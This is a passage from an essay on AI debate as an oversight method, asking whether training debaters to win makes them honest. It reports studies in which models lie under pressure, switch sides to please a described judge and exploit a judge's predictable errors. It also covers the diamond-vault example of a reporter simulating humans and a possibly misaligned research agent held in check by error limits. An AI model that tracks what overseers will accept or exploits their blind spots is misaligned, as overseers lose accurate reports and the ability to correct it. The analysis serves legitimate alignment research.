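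The judge's errors can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the debaters. For any number d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the best deterministic cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is given the answer after each guess, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels. These are worst-case results about artificial problems, so they don't predict how a language model will learn. But they rule out a general guarantee that debaters will rarely make mistakes if the judge is almost always right.

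For a real system, a developer would need direct evidence. Buhl and colleagues point out that a plateau in rewards shows only that training has settled somewhere. One test they suggest for whether a debater is avoiding winning moves is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob against her, and see whether her reward falls. They do not yet know how to get robust evidence of this kind, and they call its absence "a major gap."

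### From true answers to sincere ones

Suppose these problems can be solved and C1 holds. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in its research agenda that debate currently "targets correctness, rather than honesty." It adds that, intuitively, "honesty is necessary for correctness but not sufficient." If honesty is necessary, a reliably correct system must be honest, which is roughly P3.

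P3 has some support. A system that correctly answers thousands of unfamiliar questions can't have memorised the answers, so something in it has to track the facts. The simplest way to produce a true answer is then to report what this part indicates. A less direct method would need extra machinery to reach the same answers, and training might tend to remove machinery that earns no reward. The reward would still not depend on what the system believes, but the learning process could favour sincerity because it is simple.

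But a debater needs much of the extra machinery anyway, because to win it has to anticipate what Bob will say and what the judge will accept. It then needs little more to choose its opening answer in the same way. If the judge is sound, this method will arrive at the true answer, and its answers will differ from reports of belief only where the judge errs. So it is unclear which method is simpler for a debater, even if reporting a belief would be simpler for a system that only answered questions. Barnes and Christiano expect that, where nobody can check the truth, almost any incentives will tend to reward the answer that sounds plausible to supervisors over the one the AI thinks best.

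It may also be hard to tell whether a system believes an answer or only predicts that it would win. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could simulate a debate before answering, and they think arguing against oneself is a good way to reason. A person who does this and is persuaded by one side has formed a belief, but a debater might do it just to find out which answer would win. One test is whether the system relies on the answer elsewhere, for instance when it makes plans that no judge will review. Shah would prefer to define honest answers by what the AI believes, but says "there's no easy way to define what beliefs an AI system has."

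UK AISI lists formally defining honesty among the problems it wants researchers to solve. Until they do, P3 is an intuition added to the theorem, not something the theorem proves.

P4 goes further, because a standing disposition would have to hold when the questions and rewards change. The prover-estimator theorem covers only answers to questions drawn from a fixed distribution, under a fixed reward. Buhl and colleagues do not rely on a standing disposition. They would keep debating the system's answers and retraining it for as long as it is in use, partly because it might be behaving well only to get through training.

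### Sincere debaters who lose

Sincere debaters don't always win. If they did, the reward would at least favour sincerity indirectly. Alice loses if she sincerely argues that 91 is prime, and she should lose if the aim is true answers. More worryingly, a debater can be both sincere and correct and still lose.

Barnes and Christiano give an example in which a claim is 98% likely to be true. One debater says 98%, and the other says 99.99%. If the judge checks the claim and prefers whoever was closer, the overconfident debater wins 98 times out of 100. Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, which penalizes the rare miss so heavily that a debater does best on average by stating the probability it actually holds. This comes close to rewarding sincerity, but if the score depends on a fallible judge's ruling, the debater does best by stating how likely it thinks the judge is to rule the claim true.

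Other sincere debaters lose because they can't explain what they know. Barnes and Christiano looked at two honest arguments about physics problems. Each already had around 30 parts with less than half of it laid out. Where the judge would have to decide, the debaters disagreed only slightly, at most about 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. An expert may be right to trust an intuition built up over many problems but have no argument for it that a layperson could check. Even an expert who wins may have to use an argument that played no part in forming the belief.

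This would matter for the research agent Buhl and colleagues have in mind, because they suspect that good taste in choosing research directions may be hard to defend by deduction. Under the prover-estimator protocol, Alice also loses if her only argument is unstable, even when both debaters know she is right.

Demski gives an extreme example in which Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no argument could establish this. "Fish" is then the true answer, but it can't win a debate. Shah replies that an AI could not reasonably believe it either, and that the right answer is that nobody can know. That seems correct for Plato's lunch, but it doesn't cover a case where a system knows something it can't justify to people, which Shah explicitly sets aside.

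Each such loss teaches the debater to drop an answer it can't defend, even if it still believes that answer. If the judge rewards well-argued admissions of ignorance, as Irving and colleagues recommend, the debater may learn to say that the question can't be settled. Otherwise it may learn to give an answer that it thinks is wrong but can defend.

### Whether true answers are enough

Some supporters of debate can accept all of this, because their case for safety needs only C1. Buhl and colleagues assume that their research agent may be "as egregiously misaligned as possible given the constraints of training." They ask only how much harm the agent could do if debate training keeps its error rate low.

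The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a research question and let it run for, say, 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and they reset the datacentre. They then hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it passes every one. To sabotage the research, the agent would have to take a certain number of bad actions without being caught. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most one in a thousand is bad, which allows at most ten bad actions. If producing a false paper that passes the debates would require fifty, the agent can't do it, whatever it believes or wants.

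This reply avoids the hardest parts of the inference to honesty. It doesn't require anyone to define belief or find it inside a network, and it works even if P3 and P4 are both false. It does need a reliable limit on the error rate, so P1 and P2 must hold to a known degree. It also needs constant retraining and a setting in which a few errors do little damage.

UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats errors as randomly distributed, but an advanced system might choose where to make them. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible. That works as long as a small number of errors can't cause a disaster. They say this condition probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a single action might cause a disaster before the system could be retrained.

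They hope to extend the method to such systems, for instance by having the agent propose many actions and checking them before it takes any. They also suggest that a proven limit on errors should in practice make people take seriously the possibility that the system shares its developers' intentions, or at least is not badly misaligned. This infers the system's intentions from its correct answers, and it needs a defence for the same reason that P3 does.

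## True answers the debater does not believe

According to P3, a system whose answers are reliably true is saying what it believes. A debater that reliably gave true answers it disbelieved would be a counterexample. Alice gave one such answer when she miscounted the primes, got 26, and answered 25 because she expected 25 to win. It is easy to imagine a person doing this, but it is less clear what would make it true that a language model believes 26 while writing 25, or how anyone could tell.

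### What it takes for a model to believe something

In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed defining belief by behaviour. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false.

Suppose Alice has to set out 91 chairs in equal rows, with at least two rows and at least two chairs in each. If she sets out 7 rows of 13, she is acting as though 91 is not prime. If she had observed that 91 was prime, she would have said the job was impossible. By this definition she believes that 91 is not prime, whatever she has told a judge. If she would have acted the same either way, her behaviour can't show what she believes. Researchers can test an AI system this way without a theory of machine minds, by changing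 what it observes and checking whether its behaviour changes.

People act on their goals as well as their beliefs, and models presumably do too. So in a debate, Alice's answer may reflect only what she expects the judge to accept. The chairs example avoids this problem because no judge's opinion matters there. But a system that was scored throughout training may treat every task as something a judge will score.

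A model might also set out the chairs correctly and still call 91 prime in a quiz because it handles the two tasks in unrelated ways. Its behaviour as a whole would then fit neither the belief that 91 is prime nor the belief that it isn't. Under the definition, an agent can't believe both a proposition and its negation, so it is unclear what such a model believes.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. We can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a model can't collect winnings. They also point out that models did little besides produce text, which is less true now that models carry out long tasks as agents. Their proposal to look inside the model has held up better. Researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model, so they can look for an internal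 tag that marks sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein would call such a tag belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions.

- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, for example on whether Paris is in France.
- **Coherence:** the tags respect logic and don't depend on wording. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the tag "true", so should "the dog is to the left of the cup".
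- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the tags in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job candidates.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tags to produce its output. If researchers flip the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some sceptics' argument that no tag could amount to a belief because a language model only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans still form true beliefs because true beliefs are useful. Likewise, a debater trained to win may have beliefs, but its training doesn't show that its answers express them.

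The conditions are hardest to apply where debate would be most useful. Accuracy can be checked only on settled questions, so Herrmann and Levinstein would exclude questions such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct or whether most people benefit from multivitamins. They also accept that models may contain nothing that meets the four conditions, in which case they think it would be unhelpful to say that models have beliefs. A debater without beliefs could never be honest in the sense of Evans and colleagues, because it would not believe anything it said.

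### Three debaters who are right

A debater can win with a true answer she does not believe if someone else chooses the answer for her. Suppose an experimenter assigns Alice, like a defence lawyer, the claim that a suspect is innocent. She thinks he is guilty but argues well and wins, and he is in fact innocent. If the police asked her privately where to look for more evidence, she would send them to the suspect's house, so by the behavioural definition she believes he is guilty.

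People in this position often come to believe what they argue. Schwardmann and colleagues (2022) studied debating competitions that assign sides at random, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Before the debaters knew their side, those who would argue for a proposition were no more likely to believe it than those who would argue against it. Fifteen minutes into their preparation, those arguing for it had become more convinced that it was true. Alice might likewise come to believe in her client, and she would then be sincere as well as right, but only because of the side she was assigned.

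Now suppose Alice can choose her answer, and the question is what dose of a medicine is safe. She has misread a study and thinks the official dose is too high. But she expects the judge to trust the official guidance, so she defends that dose and wins. The guidance is correct, so her answer is true, and her argument may be sound. But she would have given the same answer if the guidance had been wrong.

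The debater's success is luck if the judge defers to official guidance, but it depends much less on luck if the judge can check each step against good evidence. One test would be to show her strong evidence against the official dose and tell her that the judge will never see it. If her belief changes but her answer doesn't, she was never reporting her belief.

A debater might also have no view to report. Asked whether a city should build a tram line, it picks the side that is easier to argue, though it could have argued the other just as well. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to depart from it, this debater only has to keep track of what will persuade the judge. Changing the facts would change its behaviour only if it also changed what would persuade, so under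 the behavioural definition the debater has no belief about trams.

Some evidence suggests that current models' views are not very settled. *MillStone* (2025) found that all the models it tested changed their stance on many debatable issues when the prompt contained arguments. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a study of models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in which all of them changed their stated beliefs in long conversations, some after a user argued with them and some after just reading more about the subject.

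This doesn't show that the models had no prior views. Someone who changes their mind on hearing a good argument did have a view before, and *MillStone* also found that models have strong prior opinions on many issues. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be within one conversation. A more telling test would be whether bad arguments move a model as easily as good ones. If they do, the model looks more like the debater with the tram line.

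In the debate game, Alice commits to her opening answer before Bob argues, so the answer is sincere only if she believes it when she commits to it.

### Whether a debate move is an assertion

People do not accuse a barrister of lying for calling a guilty client innocent, or an actor for claiming to be Hamlet, because everyone present knows that they are not giving their own opinions. If a debater's arguments are understood the same way, we cannot judge its honesty by whether it believes the answer it argues for.

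Irving and colleagues reply, under the heading "No one is forced to lie," that the players, unlike barristers, choose their own side, and that the game rewards nobody specifically for fooling the judge. They hope that such a player will persuade by bringing out subtle points the other player missed, without "misleading salesmanship".

This reply seems right about the opening answer. A traveller who asks where to go on holiday and reads "Alaska" takes it as the system's recommendation. It would be strange for the developer to explain later that the answer was only the first move in a game, especially since the system is meant to give such answers without debate.

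The speeches that follow are harder to classify, because the players can choose freely only at the start. Suppose Alice has recommended Alaska and Bob has recommended Bali, and she then realises that Hawaii is better than both. Irving and colleagues say that if she switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This rule usefully keeps the debate on a single line of argument, so the judge doesn't have to consider everything relevant to holidays. But it means Alice must either lose or defend Alaska as a barrister would, even though she no longer thinks it is the best answer.

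Even when Alice is free to choose her answer at the start, she may not choose the one she believes. She may instead choose the one she thinks is most likely to win. Whether models do this is an empirical question.

### What debaters choose to defend

Carro, Mester and colleagues, who later compared human and AI judges, tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They objected that previous experiments had treated lying as defending the wrong answer, whatever the debater thought. They wanted to know what debaters believed before the debate started, and they used subjective questions, which have no official answer.

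They began with 300 questions. Most were moral choices, such as whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than they really have. Fifty were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to take a clear side in no more than 50 words, and the team recorded each model's most frequent answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145. On more than half of the original questions, at least one model had no view that stayed the same when the question was reworded.

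Next, they told each model that it was an expert debater whose goal was to convince a judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model. In one case, the model put duty above retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

The models often abandoned their own view and chose the judge's when the team described the judge to them, but they rarely did so without a description. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) both in debates and in "consultancy", where one model argues without an opponent and the judge asks questions. Having an opponent had no consistent effect on how often models switched. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

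The prompt told the models to win, and arguing for what the judge already thinks is a sensible way to do that, so their switching doesn't show that they would hide their opinion from someone who sincerely asked for it. But debate training would give them the same goal, and even without that training they could pursue it by choosing their answer to suit the judge. When a debater is free to choose its side, the choice is therefore weak evidence that it believes that side.

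Carro and colleagues then held the debates. In the main format, the debaters spoke simultaneously, and each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides in between. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. The prompts forbade conceding, so about half of these speeches were assigned advocacy, like a barrister's. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team told it to be objective and never gave it the vindictive or otherwise biased character they had described to the debaters.

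All four models won more often when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it, though the size of the difference varied. In a second format, where the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own view. It finished well behind o3 overall because it did much worse when it had to argue against its own view.

Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Another explanation seems at least as good. In the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whichever debater argued for it, and Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The judge and the debaters probably share many moral views, since their developers trained them on similar text and towards similar standards of conduct. If they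 all think that the trainer shouldn't invent certifications, whoever defends that position has both the better case and a judge that already agrees. A debater would then do better when defending its own view, even if believing a position made no difference to how well it argued.

A cleaner test would use questions on which two debaters disagree. If believing an answer helps a debater argue for it, each should argue for its own answer better than the other debater argues for that same answer.

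*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, gives some reason to worry about sympathetic judges. The researchers found that models confuse rhetorical quality with agreement. Even when told to assess only the rhetoric, models scored a bare assertion that fitted their training higher than a well-crafted argument against it.

That bias makes another result of the debate study rather surprising. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments in which one model had argued both for and against its own view on a question. GPT-5-chat judged the arguments *against* the writer's view to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If it shared the debaters' opinions, its bias should have led it to favor the arguments for those opinions.

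The debaters seem to have written better arguments for positions they rejected, but to have lost with them more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI. Alternatively, a debater with the weaker case may have to work harder and cite more. Either way, a judge who took a clear, well-supported argument as a sign of sincerity would often be wrong.

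Carro and colleagues describe their measure of belief as relatively weak. The measure meets part of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition but can't meet the accuracy condition, because the questions have no agreed answers. Many of the questions are also about what the model would do, and a model that answers that it would refuse a bribe may be describing how an assistant should behave. The researchers tested models available in 2025 and did not train any of them to debate.

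### Asking first, then applying pressure

Researchers can use factual questions to check both whether a model is right and whether it says what it thinks. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 scenarios, each built around a fact that can be looked up, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%.

The test has three steps.

1. The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, for instance while it is drafting a press statement.
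2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the fact is a matter of yes or no, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. Another model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

MASK measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with that belief. If a model believes the rate was 15% but writes "11.4%" because that figure suits its client better, MASK counts the statement as a lie even though it is true. Alice's answer of 25 would also count as a lie. MASK therefore follows the traditional definition of lying.

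Ren and colleagues were careful to pressure the model without changing what it believed. They avoided prompts claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, because such a claim might reasonably convince the model. It is much harder to separate pressure from changes in belief in a debate, because the purpose of a debate is to persuade someone with evidence.

They tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the prominent models they list, the share of scenarios in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of these prominent models was clearly honest in more than 46% of scenarios. In the others, the models lied, evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date.

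The finding about scale may last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were considerably more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). In a post introducing *The MASK Benchmark*, the team says other versions of the honesty measure give somewhat weaker correlations, so they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, not that it declines. A reader of the post objected that the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

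For debate, this removes one easy argument for P3, that a system which knows more will naturally say more of what it knows. In these models, greater accuracy did not bring greater honesty. But the pressure in MASK pushes models away from the truth, whereas a sound judge pushes debaters towards it. A model that gives in easily to pressure might say false things in a MASK scenario and true things in a debate, with its beliefs having little influence on either. Someone who saw only the debate would have no reason to suspect this.

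Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that the neutral question reveals a belief. After GPT-4o answered, they asked it, outside the role it had been playing, whether its last response had been true. Its replies agreed with their classification in 83.6% of cases. Larger models also gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, as one would expect if they had firmer beliefs.

Both observations are still about what models say when asked, and a neutral question also has an expected answer, usually the textbook one. Alice, from the medicine debate, might give the official dose when asked neutrally because she has learned that questioners usually want it. MASK would then record that dose as her belief and classify her as honest.

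MASK also raises the question of what counts as an assertion. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses, which include asking the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and asking it to write disinformation. A model that writes disinformation on request has not deceived the person who requested it. Ren and colleagues count it because the text could plausibly deceive somebody else. That seems reasonable for measuring harm, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of lying. In another group of scenarios, the system prompt tells the model the relevant facts, and the test doesn't elicit a belief.

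### Reading belief from activations

A model's internal activations might show whether it believes its answers, which the answers alone can't show. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that uses some of the activations, but not the text, to infer whether the larger model takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

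An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell classified simple factual sentences as true or false with over 80% accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance. It fell even when they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. The probe had evidently learned some feature that accompanied truth in the original sentences.

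Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for a coherent feature, which required no list of correct answers. Their method was also fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations. They think this is because too many features are coherent. For example, a feature for "most Westerners believe this" gives nearly opposite results for a sentence and its negation, just as a feature for "this is true" does.

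Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones. They found that it could differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which is some evidence against a single, uniform tag for truth. To test whether models use this supposed truth signal, they altered it while a model was deciding whether a sentence was true and checked whether its decisions got worse. If altering the signal reliably makes the decisions worse, the model probably uses it to decide.

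Ren and colleagues tried to make models more honest by changing their internal activations. They compared a model's activations under prompts for honest and dishonest behaviour, then trained the model to shift its activations in the honest direction. Honesty scores on MASK rose by 6.6% for a small Llama model and by 13.1% for a larger one. Instructing the models to be honest had a similar effect (12.2% and 8.8%). With both methods, the models still lied in many scenarios. The training method finds what distinguishes a model that has been told to be honest, which may be a manner of responding rather than any particular belief.

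A probe meant to detect what a debater believes could instead detect what the debater predicts the judge will accept. Researchers have to train the probe on settled facts, because they need to know the right answers. But on settled facts, a competent judge would usually accept the true sentence and reject the false one, so the training data would rarely separate truth from the predicted verdict. Most other systems might not represent that verdict at all, but predicting it helps a debater win. The probe could therefore indicate that Alice believes the official dose is correct when she only predicts that the judge will accept it.

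To rule this out, researchers would need questions where they know both the right answer and the judge's mistake. Wang's arithmetic problem is one, since the correct total was 41 and the judge approved 31. If a debater has worked out the sum correctly and knows the judge's habits, a probe for its belief should mark 41 as true, and a probe for the verdict it expects should mark 31.

Even a probe that passed wouldn't show whether the debater had based its answer on its belief or on its prediction of the verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, so finding an accurate belief inside a debater doesn't show that its answers report that belief. To test this, researchers would have to flip the debater's internal true-or-false tag for "the total is 41" without changing its prediction of the verdict. If the opening answer stayed the same, the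 debater was not reporting what it believed.

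## Answers chosen for what the judge will accept

A debater can open with the answer it believes, and the obvious alternative policy is to open with the answer it predicts the judge will accept.

- **Belief-reporting policy:** give the answer that the system itself takes to be true.
- **Judge-tracking policy:** give the answer that, as far as the system can predict, the judge will accept once both sides have argued as well as they can.

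A debater with the second policy may know as much as one with the first, but it uses that knowledge to predict the judge's verdict.

### A thousand questions

A hypothetical debater knows the answers to 1,000 questions and can foresee every verdict. The judge accepts the true answer to 950 of the questions after the best possible debate. On the other 50, the judge accepts a particular false answer, however well the opponent argues for the truth.

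| Policy | True answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-reporting | 1,000 | 950 |
| Judge-tracking | 950 | 1,000 |

If each accepted answer earns a point, the judge-tracking debater earns 50 more points by giving 50 false answers. When the two debaters meet, they open with the same answer 950 times, and the judge-tracking debater wins all 50 debates in which they disagree.

If the judge never errs after a debate, both policies give 1,000 true answers and the judge accepts them all. Both policies then get the same reward, so rewarding wins can't move a system from one to the other. Which policy the system ends up with depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

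The judge's errors give the judge-tracking policy an advantage only if the debater can predict them. A judge who rejects the true answer at random one time in twenty also makes about 50 mistakes in 1,000. But the true answer is still the most likely to win on every question, so a debater that tracks this judge always gives it. Only systematic errors, which fall on the same questions each time, reward false answers.

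A developer might not notice which policy a debater had learned. Even with a perfect answer key, a developer who checked 20 of the judge-tracking debater's answers at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no false ones. Without an answer key, the developer might ask people who share the judge's misconceptions to grade the answers. They would approve all of the judge-tracking debater's answers and mark 50 of the belief-reporting debater's answers wrong.

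Training could also produce a debater that usually reports its beliefs but has learned the 50 exceptions one at a time. It would score as well in training as the judge-tracking debater, but on new questions it would say what it believed. So a perfect training score doesn't prove that a debater predicts verdicts in general.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a very similar pair of policies. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model inside the system computes what a plan would lead to and what the vault's camera would show, and people approve the plan if the predicted video looks good. But a plan might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, so the developers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond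 still on the pedestal?" from what the prediction model has computed.

The reporter is trained on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer. Two quite different reporters would do well on these cases.

The *direct translator* translates what the prediction model has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and gives that as the answer. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is there.

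The two reporters do equally well if the people who supply the training answers never make a mistake, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator does better because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues write that simulating the human is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since humans produced them.

A judge-tracking debater is like a human simulator, except that the person it simulates has heard the best arguments on both sides. This difference matters because an opponent could tell the judge about the fake diamond.

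Even so, Christiano and colleagues do not think debate solves the problem, although Christiano was one of the three people who proposed debate. They assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as intended, so that AI assistants do science, describe the results honestly and teach people as much as they can. People then give better training answers, and a reporter that simulates an unaided person gets some of them wrong. But a reporter that simulates a person with the best available assistance gets them all right. It fails only when the prediction model relies on something that people could not have learned even with help.

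That could happen if training a neural network is a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. If the first system used knowledge nobody could explain to tamper with the camera, the simulated person would see nothing wrong.

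This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues discard a method as soon as they can describe one plausible scenario in which it fails, and they do not say how likely this one is. Debate could still help on every question where people can follow the arguments. Of the 1,000 questions, it can move some from the 50 to the 950. The judge-tracking debater now gives true answers to those questions, but it has no more reason than before to report its beliefs.

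Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for ways to favour the direct translator that don't depend on its answers being more accurate. One is to compare answers across similar cases. If two plans are nearly identical and tampering is obvious in only one of the videos, a reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably simulating a person. Similarly, developers could ask a debater about two medicines with equally strong evidence when the judge is wrong about only one. But a simulator with information about such checks could learn to keep its answers consistent, so Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as a full solution.

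They are more optimistic about mistakes in the training answers. If a training method favoured the direct translator with no mistakes in the answers, it would probably still favour it with very few. For example, if learning the translator takes 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. The judge in the 1,000-question example is wrong 1 time in 20, which is 500 times that limit.

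One of their remedies is to penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, with an AI critic pointing out reasons for doubt. If the judge declined to rule on the 50 difficult questions, both policies would earn 950 points again. But confidence is an imperfect guide. In their study of judges' prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of people's verdicts after debates were right. The figure rose to 75% when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 27.6% of verdicts were given with that much confidence.

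### Errors a debater could predict

In the original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues worried that judges would keep believing what they already believed. In their holiday example, if nothing could change the judge's initial preference for Bali, both debaters would do best to recommend it. Whether people are open enough to argument is one of the questions they left to experiments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) classifies the mistakes that human judges made in debates about stories. In 29% of the mistaken verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after a single round. In 46%, the honest debater was partly to blame for not using the evidence better. Better debaters should make that last kind of mistake less often, but they may also get better at finding judges' false intuitions.

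A correct general belief can still mislead a judge. A judge who rightly thinks that masks protect against COVID-19 may reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. A debater that knew only the judge's general views could often guess which true claims would be hard to defend.

AI judges have other weaknesses. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Half were about logical reasoning problems, and in 11 of those 12 the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this information. In 6 of the other 12, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the reading that suited its answer.

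AI judges may err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. In 14 of 20 combinations of conditions, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. These errors reward a debater for saying something false. When a judge rejects a correct answer, the debater loses a reward it deserved, but it would gain from giving a false answer only if the judge would have accepted that answer.

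In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of expertise to check answers. An opponent who points out the flaw in an argument reduces the attention and expertise the judge needs. It is less clear how an opponent would help if the judge's values differ from those of the people the answer will affect.

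Training tends to find such weaknesses without anyone intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimising AI agents that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers penalise every mistake they notice, the system learns to stop making those, and only the mistakes they miss remain. Kovařík and Carey compare this to finding a "bug" in the judge. They add that a debater might try bribes or threats, which would work as long as the judge believed the debater could carry them out.

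Debaters can exploit the judge's errors through their choice of opening answers, and also by influencing what the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that trained debaters might steer the argument towards a strange set of questions, most of which fall within that 1%. A low error rate in ordinary use would then be weak evidence that the judge is reliable in debates.

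The post suggests letting Bob overrule a small, fixed share of the judge's answers. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many errors, wherever they fall. A commenter worries that this may give Bob too much power, because if a question depends on only a few facts, he could overrule the judge on those facts and defeat a true answer. The rule would protect the judge from some false answers, but Alice would also learn to avoid some true ones.

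### What an opponent can correct

Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent is meant to correct such errors. In the example, 50 verdicts are still wrong after the best debate, but a judge working alone might have been wrong 300 times. Whenever Alice relies on one of the judge's prejudices, Bob has a reason to expose it, and he knows as much about the judge as she does.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They gave a first opinion, discussed the claim with AI systems for three rounds and then decided. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides. In consultancy sessions, one copy argued for an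 assigned side, which was the correct one about half the time.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics benefited from debate about as much as the other judges, with their accuracy rising from 62.0% to 69.0%. But they also improved with a single adviser, so debate's advantage over the adviser was only 4.7 percentage points for them, which was not statistically significant. For judges with mainstream views, the advantage was 15.2 points, mainly because the single adviser made them much less accurate. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

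The value of having an opponent is clearest in sessions where a judge began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges were still right at the end.

These results support the reply, but the effect is modest. Debate removed about a fifth of the judges' errors, and the judges were still wrong in three sessions out of ten. Rahman and colleagues also gave the debaters instructions rather than training them to win, so the study can't show how many errors would remain once both sides had learned the judges' weaknesses.

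Results with AI judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief about a technology and then showed them debates about a related claim. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The judges may have been playing the part they were given rather than acting on a real conviction. Still, developers who replace human judges with AI models can't assume that an opposing debater will correct a mistaken judge.

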